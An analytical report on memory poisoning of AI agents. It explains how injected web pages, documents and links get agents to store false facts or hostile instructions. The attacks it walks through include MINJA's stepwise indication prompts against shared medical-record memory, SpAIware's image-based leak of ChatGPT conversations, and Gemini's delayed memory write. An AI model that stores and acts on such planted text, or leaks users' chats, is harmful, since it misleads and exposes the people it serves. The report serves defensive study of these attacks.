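# When memory poisoning of AI agents is exploitable: permissions, memory servers and user approval

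## What memory poisoning is and what an attacker needs

Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone gets an AI agent to store a false fact or a hostile instruction, which then influences what the agent does in later sessions. The attacker does not have to be present when the damage happens. Whether any damage happens depends largely on configuration: who can write to the memory, what the agent can do without asking, and what a user sees before clicking "approve".

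An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in several steps. It also has a way of planning, a memory and a set of tools (Sotiropoulos, *Agentic Security*, 2026). Tools are software that the model can call, for example to open a web page, read a mailbox or send a payment. The model only takes in and produces text. It works from its context, which is all the text available to it at a given moment, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and whatever the agent has loaded from memory.

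### What an agent remembers

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can load in later ones. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort it into facts (such as a user's preferences or a company's policies), records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can follow step by step. They consider procedures the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does.

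Content enters the store at a step called the memory write. In some assistants the language model performs the write itself, by calling a tool for saving memories. In others the job falls to a memory manager, a separate model or program that watches the conversation and decides what to keep. Dash and colleagues count four events that can set off a write:

- The agent comes across an explicit instruction to remember something, and carries it out.
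- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as to save anything relevant, and the model judges that some new content qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long conversation into a summary, because its context is full or the session is ending.
- The agent turns a task that it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction specifies the exact content of the memory. In the other cases the model selects what to store, so an attacker doesn't need a command and can instead supply material that looks worth keeping.

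Retrieval is the step that puts stored content back into the model's context. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the whole cycle with two operations:

memory after session *t* = U(memory after session *t* − 1, full record of session *t*)

content loaded for session *t* = ρ(memory after session *t* − 1, the user's request)

U stands for the operations the system performs when it writes to memory (extracting, merging, summarising), and ρ for those it performs when it searches. The full record of a session includes the results of tool calls, so text from a web page that the agent read in session 3 can pass through U into the store and come back through ρ in session 4 or session 40. In some products, a model with a memory tool can also write in the middle of a session, but the text follows the same route.

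### How it differs from an ordinary injection

Memory poisoning often exploits a general weakness of language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in its design enforces a boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from content the agent reads rather than from the user.

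In an assistant without persistent memory, the effect of such an injection typically ends with the session. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the security analyst David Kasabji says that memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". The hidden text may only instruct the agent to write to memory, so the session in which it arrives can look entirely normal. It may also contain no instruction, only a false statement that the agent saves as useful. Once stored, the entry looks like any other. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes assistants treating planted entries as the user's own legitimate preferences.

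The boundary is a little blurred in practice. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, groups memory and chat threads together in *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. Its entry *Thread* covers instructions that last only for the rest of one conversation, but MITRE notes that a conversation can stretch over several sessions. Persistent memory differs because its content outlives the conversation and turns up in new ones.

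OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists Memory & Context Poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). It released the list in December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The entry covers corrupted short-term context and corrupted document collections as well as persistent memory. One of the entry's leads writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* that the core issue is what happens when an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it.

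### Three steps, and the chance of passing all of them

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) defines three steps in a successful attack. The system must store the memory that the attacker intended, a later request must bring that memory back into the context, and the agent must then behave in line with the attacker's goal rather than the user's true intent.

Each step can fail independently. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory manager may discard the content or summarise it until nothing harmful is left, so a write succeeds only if the attacker's meaning survives. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a stored entry then lies dormant until a user makes a request close enough to it, and in the meantime the system may delete it in favour of newer memories or merge it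 into an older one. An agent can also load a false memory without doing anything harmful with it.

Pulipaka and colleagues represent each step by an indicator that equals 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it fails, and they count an attack as successful when the product of the three is 1. The average of that product over many documents, attack goals and later requests is the probability that all three steps succeed. By the chain rule of probability it splits into:

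P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieval | write) × P(action | retrieval)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last factor needs only "retrieval" after the bar, because an agent cannot retrieve an entry that was never stored. If any factor is zero, the attack fails. A high write rate, such as the 99.8% that Pulipaka and colleagues reached on GPT-5.5, is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous an attack is.

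"Attack success rate" means the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal, and each study defines that goal for itself. Dash and colleagues use the term for the write alone, and report a second rate for retrieval and action together, measured only on trials where the write succeeded. For an attack that waits for the user to type a routine "yes", the write succeeded in 68% of trials on the agent OpenClaw and 76% on the agent Hermes. After a successful write, the stored entry influenced a later session in 14% of cases on OpenClaw and 93% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents retrieve memories. Hermes loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw loads memories only when the agent runs a search.

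The formula covers a single later session, but a poisoned entry can persist across many. If the agent had a 10% chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it in each session, and sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 sessions would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real sessions are not independent, since an entry unrelated to what a user asks about in one session is likely to be unrelated in the next, but a single write still gives the attacker repeated chances.

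In this report, exploitability means the chance that all three steps succeed in a given deployment, together with the harm the resulting action can do. An attack that works one time in ten is a nuisance if it biases a restaurant recommendation, but a serious problem if it causes a bank transfer.

### Where the attacker stands

How hard it is to write to memory depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker with direct access to the store can insert an entry, so P(write) is close to 1. AgentPoison, an earlier attack, relied on this kind of access. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises that assumption, arguing that real attackers typically have only the agent's chat interface. Conventional access control is also designed to stop attackers from editing the database.

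An attacker with an ordinary user account can do less. They can talk to the agent and try to get things stored, but if every user has a separate memory, they can only poison their own. The account becomes dangerous when several users share a memory store, because what one user tells the agent can then end up in another user's context.

The weakest attacker controls only content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. Both Dash and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues study this attacker, who cannot see the memory, cannot speak as the user, and is absent from the later session. More people can attack from this position than from any other, since anyone can publish a web page. Many systems retrieve memories by similarity of meaning, so an attacker who can guess what users will ask about can partly make up for not seeing the memory by wording the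 false entry to resemble those requests.

### The confused deputy

These attackers need an agent that has permission to make a payment or read a mailbox, but they don't need that permission themselves. Computer security has long called such an agent a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler with access to a file that its users could not access.

UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a compiler (a program that translates source code) that recorded each user's computing time in a billing file. Ordinary users could not write to that file, but the compiler could. A later feature let users choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler held authority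 from both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority on the user's behalf.

An agent is a deputy in the same sense, because someone else can trick it into using its authority for them. David C argues that language models are worse than the compiler in that programmers can repair a classic confused deputy, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. Persistent memory adds a delay, so by the time the agent acts, the web page that misled it is no longer in the context, and the false entry may look like something the user said.

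### Which controls affect which step

Controls on writing lower P(write). Write permissions determine which people and programs can write to the store. Isolation keeps users' memories apart, and it can also stop the agent from treating outside content as equal to the user's own words when it decides what to save. A narrow policy on what the agent may store helps too. Dash and colleagues got plainly stated false facts into memory in 8% of trials on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes, which has a more permissive policy.

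Another defense is to filter incoming text for injections, but filters work best on text that resembles a command. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the most accurate, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation and 43% of those without.

Retrieval rules determine which memory entries an agent can retrieve, and for which requests. They lower P(retrieval | write), and they work much better with provenance, a record of where a memory came from and who or what caused the agent to write it. Provenance doesn't block anything by itself, but a system can use it to rank entries from web pages below entries from the user, or to leave out the web entries when the task involves money.

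Provenance makes other rules possible at the action step. David C recommends a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to sensitive tools. With persistent memory, the agent can retrieve the stranger's text weeks later, and a system without provenance can't determine that the rule applies. Taint tracking extends the same idea by marking untrusted content and everything derived from it.

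The remaining controls limit the action itself. A permission is something the agent can technically do, such as send money, and removing it caps the harm whatever the memory contains. An allowlist names the only destinations, tools or servers the agent may use. An approval flow is the set of points where the agent stops and asks the user to accept or refuse, and what the user sees at each point. The agent can also ask for approval earlier, before it saves a memory.

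### One false contact, three agents

In an invented example, an employee asks a purchasing agent to compare packaging suppliers. One web page it reads contains the false claim that a supplier the company already uses has a new accounts contact and new bank details. The agent's policy is to save useful business information, so it may save these details. A month later, the employee brings up an invoice from that supplier. If there is a 50% chance that the agent saves the false details and a 60% chance that it retrieves them once saved, they are in its context 30% of the time.

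If the agent can only answer questions, it can at most pass on the wrong details to the employee. Suppose it does so in nine cases out of ten, which makes the attack's overall chance of getting this far 27%. The employee would still have to make the payment, and a call to the supplier's old number would expose the fraud.

If the agent drafts payments for approval, the attacker also needs an employee to accept the false draft. If employees accept one false draft in three, the chance of a fraudulent payment is 9%. That acceptance rate depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. A request with only the supplier's name and the amount looks exactly like last month's, but showing that the account number has changed, and that the new one came from a web page, gives the employee a reason to stop. Sotiropoulos describes a failure of this kind under another OWASP entry, ASI09, which covers misplaced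 trust in agents. In that example, a poisoned memory influences an assistant's policy checks on a supplier payment, the assistant reports that the payment has passed, and a finance operator approves the fraud.

If the agent pays invoices without being asked, the attack's chance of success rises back to 27%, the same as for the agent that only answers, but each success now costs the company the full amount of the invoice. An allowlist of verified bank accounts would block the payment even with the false entry in the agent's context, as long as the agent cannot add accounts to the list from its own memory.

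## A memory shared by several users: MINJA and its retest on medical records

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. They save finished tasks in it and look up similar ones as examples when a new request comes in. With MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), an ordinary user can plant bad examples in this memory that mislead the agent when it works for someone else.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that needed both direct access to the store and a particular trigger phrase in the victim's request. An optimisation algorithm found phrases that reliably bring up the planted records. In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, the agents retrieved planted records 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Direct access is plausible if an outside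 company hosts the store, or if the agent draws on pages that anyone can edit. But an ordinary user of a hospital's agent can't edit its database or put a phrase into a colleague's question.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed MINJA to test whether such a user could poison the memory anyway.

### How an agent comes to write its own bad examples

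The agents in their study save each task as the user's request and the agent's reasoning steps. For a new request, the agent retrieves the few stored requests that most resemble it and loads them, with their reasoning, as worked examples. Language models tend to imitate worked examples, so the memory improves the agent's work, but a bad example does damage.

Suppose the attacker wants every question about patient A to return the data of patient B. A doctor who asks for A's prescriptions would then see B's. The attacker needs a stored record in which the request looks like a normal question about A but the reasoning goes to B. The agent wouldn't produce such a record on its own, so the attacker leads it there gradually:

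1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and appends a false but plausible reason to consult B's data instead. Dong and colleagues call the added text an indication prompt.
2. The agent repeats the false reason at the start of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange as an example.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the added text cut off. The agent now retrieves its own earlier answer as an example, so it needs less prompting to reason the same way.
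4. After four or five cuts the added text is gone, and the agent saves a record with an ordinary question and false reasoning.

This final record is the most useful to the attacker because records are retrieved by comparing requests, and its request closely resembles what a real user will type. The attacker repeats the process with different questions about patient A, so that at least one record is likely to match whatever the victim asks.

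### What Dong and colleagues measured

The MINJA paper tested its attack on three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about patients by writing and running code on hospital databases, and RAP shops in a simulated web store with 1.18 million real products. The third was a simple, custom-built question-answering agent, tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each set-up had nine experiments with different swaps. Most experiments shuffled 15 attack questions among 50 harmless requests from other users, then tested the agent on 30 new questions from the victim. The MMLU experiments were smaller.

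The injection rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning. Attack success is the share of the victim's later questions for which the agent did so.

| Agent and model | Data | What the attacker swaps | Injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III (hospital records) | Patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU (intensive-care records) | Medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
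| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | Product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | Product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | Answer letter | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | Answer letter | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success averaged 98.2% and attack success 76.8%. Injection success exceeded 95% in all six set-ups, while attack success exceeded 70% in three. The attack-success figure covers writing to memory, retrieval and action together, because Dong and colleagues tested the victim's questions whether or not the injections had worked. However, the "action" is only the agent's reasoning. Nobody received a wrong prescription, and a clinician might still have noticed the mistake.

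The agents' performance on unrelated questions barely changed in the medical and shopping tests, so monitoring general quality would not have revealed the attack. On MMLU, performance fell by about 10 percentage points.

Checks on what the agents saved did little to stop the attack. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved everything. RAP saved only tasks that the user judged it had done correctly, which is weak protection when the user is the attacker.

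### What separate memories would change

MINJA depends on the agent being configured so that all users share a memory bank, which Dong and colleagues state as an assumption. They argue that shared memory banks are common because agents need examples from many different uses. In a hospital, for instance, one doctor's past questions can help the agent answer another's.

With a separate store for each user, P(retrieval | write) would be zero for everyone except the attacker.

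Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still hijack someone's account. That is true, but breaking into each victim's account is much harder than attacking a shared memory, where one ordinary account is enough to reach every user. Separate memories would still leave users open to attacks through documents that their own agents read. Separation also works only if the system attributes each request to the right person, and a memory server may rely solely on a user identifier sent with the request.

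When memories are kept separate, users no longer benefit from each other's examples. A hospital could limit that loss by keeping a shared collection of reviewed examples that ordinary sessions can read but not change, and storing each clinician's own history separately. Neither Dong and colleagues nor the researchers who later retested MINJA tried this arrangement.

### Six legitimate records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested MINJA in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They suspected that the original results depended heavily on the memory being nearly empty. They attacked a health-records agent running on GPT-4o-mini or on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The test used only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. They repeated it with 50 differently worded indication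 prompts.

The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama when the memory started empty, with two attack queries and three retrieved records. Sunil and colleagues also tested it with six legitimate records already in the memory. Four were general health questions and two concerned the victim patient. The success rate fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

Doubling the attack queries to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more records did. With five retrieved records, the success rate rose to 20% on GPT-4o-mini and 13% on Llama, and with ten it reached 38% and 27%.

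The agent ranked its memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted requests still mentioned patient B, so legitimate questions about patient A were closer to what the user typed, and the agent retrieved those instead.

This can be written as a simple condition. Let *k* be the number of records that the agent retrieves, and *L* the number of legitimate records that resemble the user's request more closely than the best planted record does. The agent retrieves a planted record only if

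*L* < *k*

In an empty store *L* is zero, so the agent always loads the planted record. With *k* = 3, three closer legitimate records keep it out. The store in the retest held only about ten records (six legitimate and four planted), so with *k* = 10 the agent would have loaded nearly all of them. Even then, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 38% of the time rather than 62%. This suggests that correct examples also make the model less likely to follow a bad one when both are loaded.

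Sunil and colleagues expect an attack on a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be very difficult. This goes further than their evidence, since *L* depends on the number of legitimate records close to the request, not the size of the store. A newly admitted patient may have no earlier questions on file. The retest also used a weaker attack than the original. In the example Sunil and colleagues print, the shortened version still contains the false claim, whereas Dong and colleagues kept shortening theirs until the claim was gone.

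Dong and colleagues had already varied the number of legitimate records, from 25 harmless queries to 100, while keeping the attacker's effort the same. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients in MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped medications in eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% for shopping with GPT-4o. They attribute the larger drop in MIMIC-III to its questions, which are short and look much alike whichever patient they concern. More traffic therefore adds more legitimate records that compete closely with the malicious ones in MIMIC-III, but not necessarily in a shop where people ask about very different products.

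### When a few planted records are enough

AgentPoison is an extreme case of the same condition. Its trigger phrase makes the victim's request resemble the planted records and almost nothing else in the store, so *L* stays near zero even when more than 99.9% of the records are legitimate.

Even without a trigger, an agent can retrieve planted records often. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, through a document containing code. When the agent ran the code, it built a memory of 110 past "experiences". Ten of these were planted records that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, and were labelled safe and validated. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted, about five times their 9% share of the memory.

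The planted records were more likely to be retrieved because their wording resembled common requests and because the agent searched its memory twice, once by shared words and once by meaning. The agent combined the top three results from each search, so a planted record only had to rank in the top three of one.

However, the 47.9% is a retrieval figure, and Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent then followed the shortcuts. The attacker's code also supplied the 100 harmless records, so the experiment doesn't test the planted ones against examples a team had built up over months. And the write depended on a generous permission, which let the agent run code it found in a document. An attacker who can get an agent to do that has more direct ways to cause harm than poisoning its memory.

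*MemoryDojo* tests memories more like those that have been in use for a while. It loaded about 50 harmless conversations into each of five memory systems, then placed a hostile instruction in the result of a single tool call. Compared with runs without this history, all five systems retrieved the instruction less often, and the agent acted on it in fewer later tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's goal most often with Memora, in 5.3% of later tasks. But each run contained many tasks, and the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora runs, compared with 31% for A-MEM, 22% for Mem0, 13% for Graphiti and zero for Letta.

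### Why MemPoison's rates are so much higher

*MemPoison*, a July 2026 benchmark of 1,227 cases, appears to contradict the retest. In its tests of ten language models without defences, poisoned memories changed the models' answers in 54.67% (GPT-4o) to 66.87% (GPT-5) of cases.

The two results measure different things. MemPoison's undefended memory accepts every planted record, so P(write) is effectively 1. Each case has its own background history rather than a large store of other users' questions. Human reviewers had also removed or repaired cases in which the attack was unrealistic or its parts didn't work together. The 55–67% is therefore how often a well-built attack works once it is in the store and has limited competition from other records. The comparable figure from the retest is the 62% for an empty memory, not the 7% after six legitimate records.

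Some of MemPoison's attacks need several records at once. One record might mention that a company has two servers for deploying software, another that the newer server is faster, and a third that the newer server is at an address that is actually the attacker's. Each looks harmless alone, and the attack works only if the agent retrieves them together. If an attack needs *m* records, all of them must be among the *k* the agent retrieves, so no more than *k* − *m* legitimate records can rank above the lowest of them. MemPoison's agents retrieved three records, so a three-record attack would fail if even one legitimate record ranked above any of its records.

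Provenance is particularly useful against attacks spread over several records. One defence in MemPoison lowered the ranking of records from less trusted sources, such as tool results and messages from other agents. This cut the success rate of these attacks from 52% to 17%, but only from 45% to 44% for attacks that needed a single record. An attack spread over several records fails if one of them drops out of the top three, whereas a single record often stays in the top three despite the penalty.

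### What trust scores caught and missed

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the generated code looks safe, whether it fits the question, and whether the answer is correct according to the test data. Only entries with a high enough score go into the memory. An entry's score then declines with age, and the agent ignores entries that have fallen below a threshold. The same language model ran the agent and judged its output.

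With GPT-4o-mini the defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, so no entries got into memory, poisoned or otherwise. MemPoison gives an idea of how this limits an agent. It tested a control that refuses every new memory, which cut attack success to 3.7%, but the agent then answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a legitimate update.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 entries and accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had the maximum score of 1.0, so filtering at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would not have removed any of them. Lowering trust in entries as they age would not help much against a recent attack either, because an attacker can plant records just before the victim uses the agent, as Dong and colleagues point out.

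Adapted versions of the defences did better in MemPoison. Screening incoming text reduced average attack success from 62.55% to 30.82%, and cleaning and scoring the memory entries reduced it to 27.27%, with little loss of accuracy on clean tasks. Under the second method, attacks using a single harmful record succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 30% for attacks spread over several records and 37% for attacks that stay dormant until a certain situation arises. The method checks each entry when the agent saves it, and at that point the parts of an attack spread over several records look harmless.

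Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to flag attack queries. When told to look for claims that one patient's data is stored under another's name, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but on MIMIC-III it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

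Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign the record of each task it has completed and validated, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test the idea. It should stop records that enter the store through an outside document, but the agent itself writes MINJA's records, so it would sign them too unless the false reasoning was caught during validation. A useful provenance record would have to identify the user whose request led to the memory.

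A check outside the language model looks more promising for catching swapped patients. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that the agent cannot change to verify any claim that a patient's data has moved. A simpler check would compare the patient number in the doctor's question with the one in the code that the agent is about to run, and stop the agent if they differ.

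## Chat assistants that save memories without asking: ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot store each user's memories separately, so someone who tried MINJA on them would poison only their own memory. An attacker can reach another person's assistant only if that person opens a document or web page, or clicks a link. A researcher showed in 2024 and 2025 that untrusted content could make ChatGPT and Gemini save memories, and in 2026 Microsoft found ordinary companies trying something similar with links. All three attacks relied on the assistant saving a memory without first showing the user the text and asking whether to keep it.

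### SpAIware: a stored instruction that leaked later conversations

The security researcher Johann Rehberger published the ChatGPT attack in September 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Mac app and combined two weaknesses.

One weakness was that when a user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document, text in it could take control of the model and make it call its memory tool. The other was that ChatGPT could display images from outside servers, which gave attackers a way to get data out. To display an image, an app has to request its web address, and that address can carry extra text to whoever runs the server.

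Rehberger's web page got ChatGPT to store an instruction to keep requesting such an image, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers as the extra text. The image could be invisible. ChatGPT loaded the instruction into every new conversation, so the attacker kept receiving both sides of the user's chats long after the user had left the page. In the formula above, P(retrieval | write) was close to 1, and the harmful action needed no approval because ChatGPT displayed the images without asking.

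Rehberger demonstrated the attack on video but didn't measure how often it worked. The text he first planted stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find a way around the change.

The report history shows how OpenAI handled each weakness:

- **April 2023:** Rehberger reports that ChatGPT can leak data through images.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI introduces a check on image and link addresses, but only in the web version.
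- **April 2024:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT's memory, as it recounts in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026).
- **May 2024:** Rehberger reports that outside content can plant false memories. OpenAI closes the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.
- **June 2024:** Rehberger submits a demonstration that combines the planted memory with the leak.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI fixes the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, and Rehberger presents the attack at a conference on 20 September.

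Rehberger used the same memory write in June that he had reported in May, and it became much more dangerous once he paired it with a way to send data out. OpenAI had already known about the image leak for a year when it first responded to him. That response makes some sense if a false memory can only make ChatGPT give wrong answers, which is a familiar problem with language models.

### What the fix closed and what it left open

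OpenAI's address check determines whether an app can safely display an image or link. Each app had to run the check itself, and the iPhone app didn't. In 2024, Rehberger found the same gap in the Mac and Android apps. The September fix closed the gap on the Mac, although Rehberger notes that apps with the check can still leak some information.

Even after the fix, a website or document could still store arbitrary memories in ChatGPT, according to Embrace The Red. An attacker could no longer use this route to read a user's conversations, but could still plant misinformation or steer the user towards a scam.

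Blocking the assistant's route for sending data out was a sensible first priority, but it is less satisfactory as a permanent fix, because a false memory can outlast the product version in which an attacker planted it, and a new feature may give the assistant another route.

Google took a similar approach with Gemini. According to Techzine, it stopped earlier data leaks by restricting how Gemini displays links, but took no further steps against the underlying injection technique. Rehberger used that technique on Gemini's memory.

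### An ordinary reply that saves a memory

Gemini already had some protection against this kind of write. It generally does not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and the restriction appeared to cover its memory tool. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, Rehberger got around it by making the instruction wait for the user's next message:

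1. The user uploads a document and asks Gemini to summarise it.
2. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini add a conditional request to its summary. If the user gives one of several ordinary replies, Gemini should save certain false facts about them.
3. The summary ends by offering to tell the user more about the subject.
4. The user replies, and Gemini saves the false facts as though the user had asked it to.

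In the demonstration, the false claims were harmless ones about the user's age and tastes. Rehberger then asked Gemini for his age to confirm that it had saved the false information.

The user's reply triggered the memory write, but it was not informed approval. The user was answering a question about whether they wanted to read more, and had no reason to think the answer would change Gemini's memory. The trigger replies included "no", so a user who declined the offer would also have saved the memory.

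The planted request appeared in the summary, so an attentive user could have spotted it. But a sentence in the middle of a summary is easy to miss, and it doesn't look like a request for permission from Google.

Gemini's restriction failed because it didn't track where the instruction came from across messages. When Gemini called the memory tool, the latest message came from the user, but the instruction about what to save came from the document. Taint tracking could have kept the instruction linked to the document. Rehberger recommends a simpler rule, that the assistant ask for confirmation before every sensitive tool call once a conversation contains untrusted content. The weakness isn't specific to Gemini. Dash and colleagues tested the same kind of attack, using a routine "yes", on OpenClaw and Hermes.

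### Was Google right to call the risk low?

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the technique behind it. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix.

There is a reasonable case for the likelihood rating. The user has to open a malicious document, continue the conversation, overlook the planted text, and ignore the notice that Gemini displays when it saves a memory. At the time, only paying subscribers had the feature. Rehberger describes the attack as partly social engineering, or deceiving a person. But he adds that getting someone to continue a conversation is probably not difficult, and that hidden instructions will be harder to notice as models handle longer texts.

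The impact rating is harder to defend as a general judgement, because the impact depends on what the memory contains and what Gemini can do with it. A false age is trivial, whereas a false contact for a bank could be costly. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes later research that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The researchers sorted them into five classes, including permanent memory poisoning, tool misuse and automatic app launching. Google would therefore need to revisit its rating whenever it gives Gemini new permissions.

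### Links that ask to be remembered

Rehberger's attacks hid instructions in content that the assistant read. Microsoft's February 2026 report on "AI recommendation poisoning" describes companies that instead put the instruction in the user's own message. Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a prompt already filled in. The companies placed such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

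This is a problem for defences that separate the user's instructions from outside content, because the prompt appears where the user's own words normally go and the user clicked the button. Even a provenance record would list the user as the source, unless the assistant recorded that the prompt came from a link.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to save to memory. Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools, including CiteMET, a software package with ready-made code for the buttons. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as others sell ways to rank higher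 in search results.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether a saved memory changed anyone's decision. It does show a memory being saved, but the example uses a fictional website. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions because of a poisoned recommendation is also hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot.

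Microsoft's business customers should be able to collect some of the missing evidence. Microsoft published search queries that find these links in emails and Teams messages and identify employees who clicked them. But a count of clicks would not show whether the assistant then stored the claim and used it, which is the result that matters most.

### How much real-world use has anyone seen?

Microsoft's report is good evidence that people outside research are trying to write to assistants' memories, but it can't establish how common the practice is. The count comes from links in emails, so it would miss a button on a website whose links nobody had emailed. It also doesn't show how often each prompt appeared, which could be on a single page or on every page of a large site. A search of links would also miss hidden text of the kind Rehberger used, because that text never appears in a link.

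Microsoft stresses that every case involved real companies rather than hackers or scammers. This is partly because the 50 prompts it counted were attempts to influence memory for promotional purposes. A criminal's prompt might not have been counted, and a careful criminal would avoid obvious phrases such as "trusted source", which Microsoft recommends searching for.

In November 2026, O'Flaherty still described memory poisoning as a technique researchers were warning about. Microsoft found that businesses are already trying a simple version of it to promote themselves, but reported no case of criminals using it to steal data or money.

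That lack of evidence could reflect low use, poor detection, or some of each. Victims of ransomware find out quickly because they can't open their files, but a person whose assistant favours one company may never suspect anything, or may not connect the advice to a button they clicked weeks earlier. Still, on current evidence, an ordinary user of a chat assistant is more likely to encounter a biased recommendation than spyware.

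Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased recommendations can do serious harm. Microsoft also suggests that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust its comment sections, where anyone can post, but did not test this.

### A request, a notice or a list

An assistant can ask the user before saving a memory, notify the user afterwards, or keep a list of saved memories that the user can inspect later.

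Users have the most control when the assistant asks for approval before saving a memory and shows them the exact text and where it came from. In the SpAIware case, the user would have seen an instruction to send their conversations to an unfamiliar address. In the Gemini case, they would have seen false facts about themselves. Asking for approval would help less against recommendation poisoning, because someone who has just read a useful article may be happy to save its publisher as a trusted source, especially if the request doesn't show that the publisher wrote the prompt.

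Requests to save memories also interrupt people. An assistant that saves many small details would have to ask constantly, and users who keep seeing harmless requests may start to accept them without reading. Approvals for commands and software installations have the same problem.

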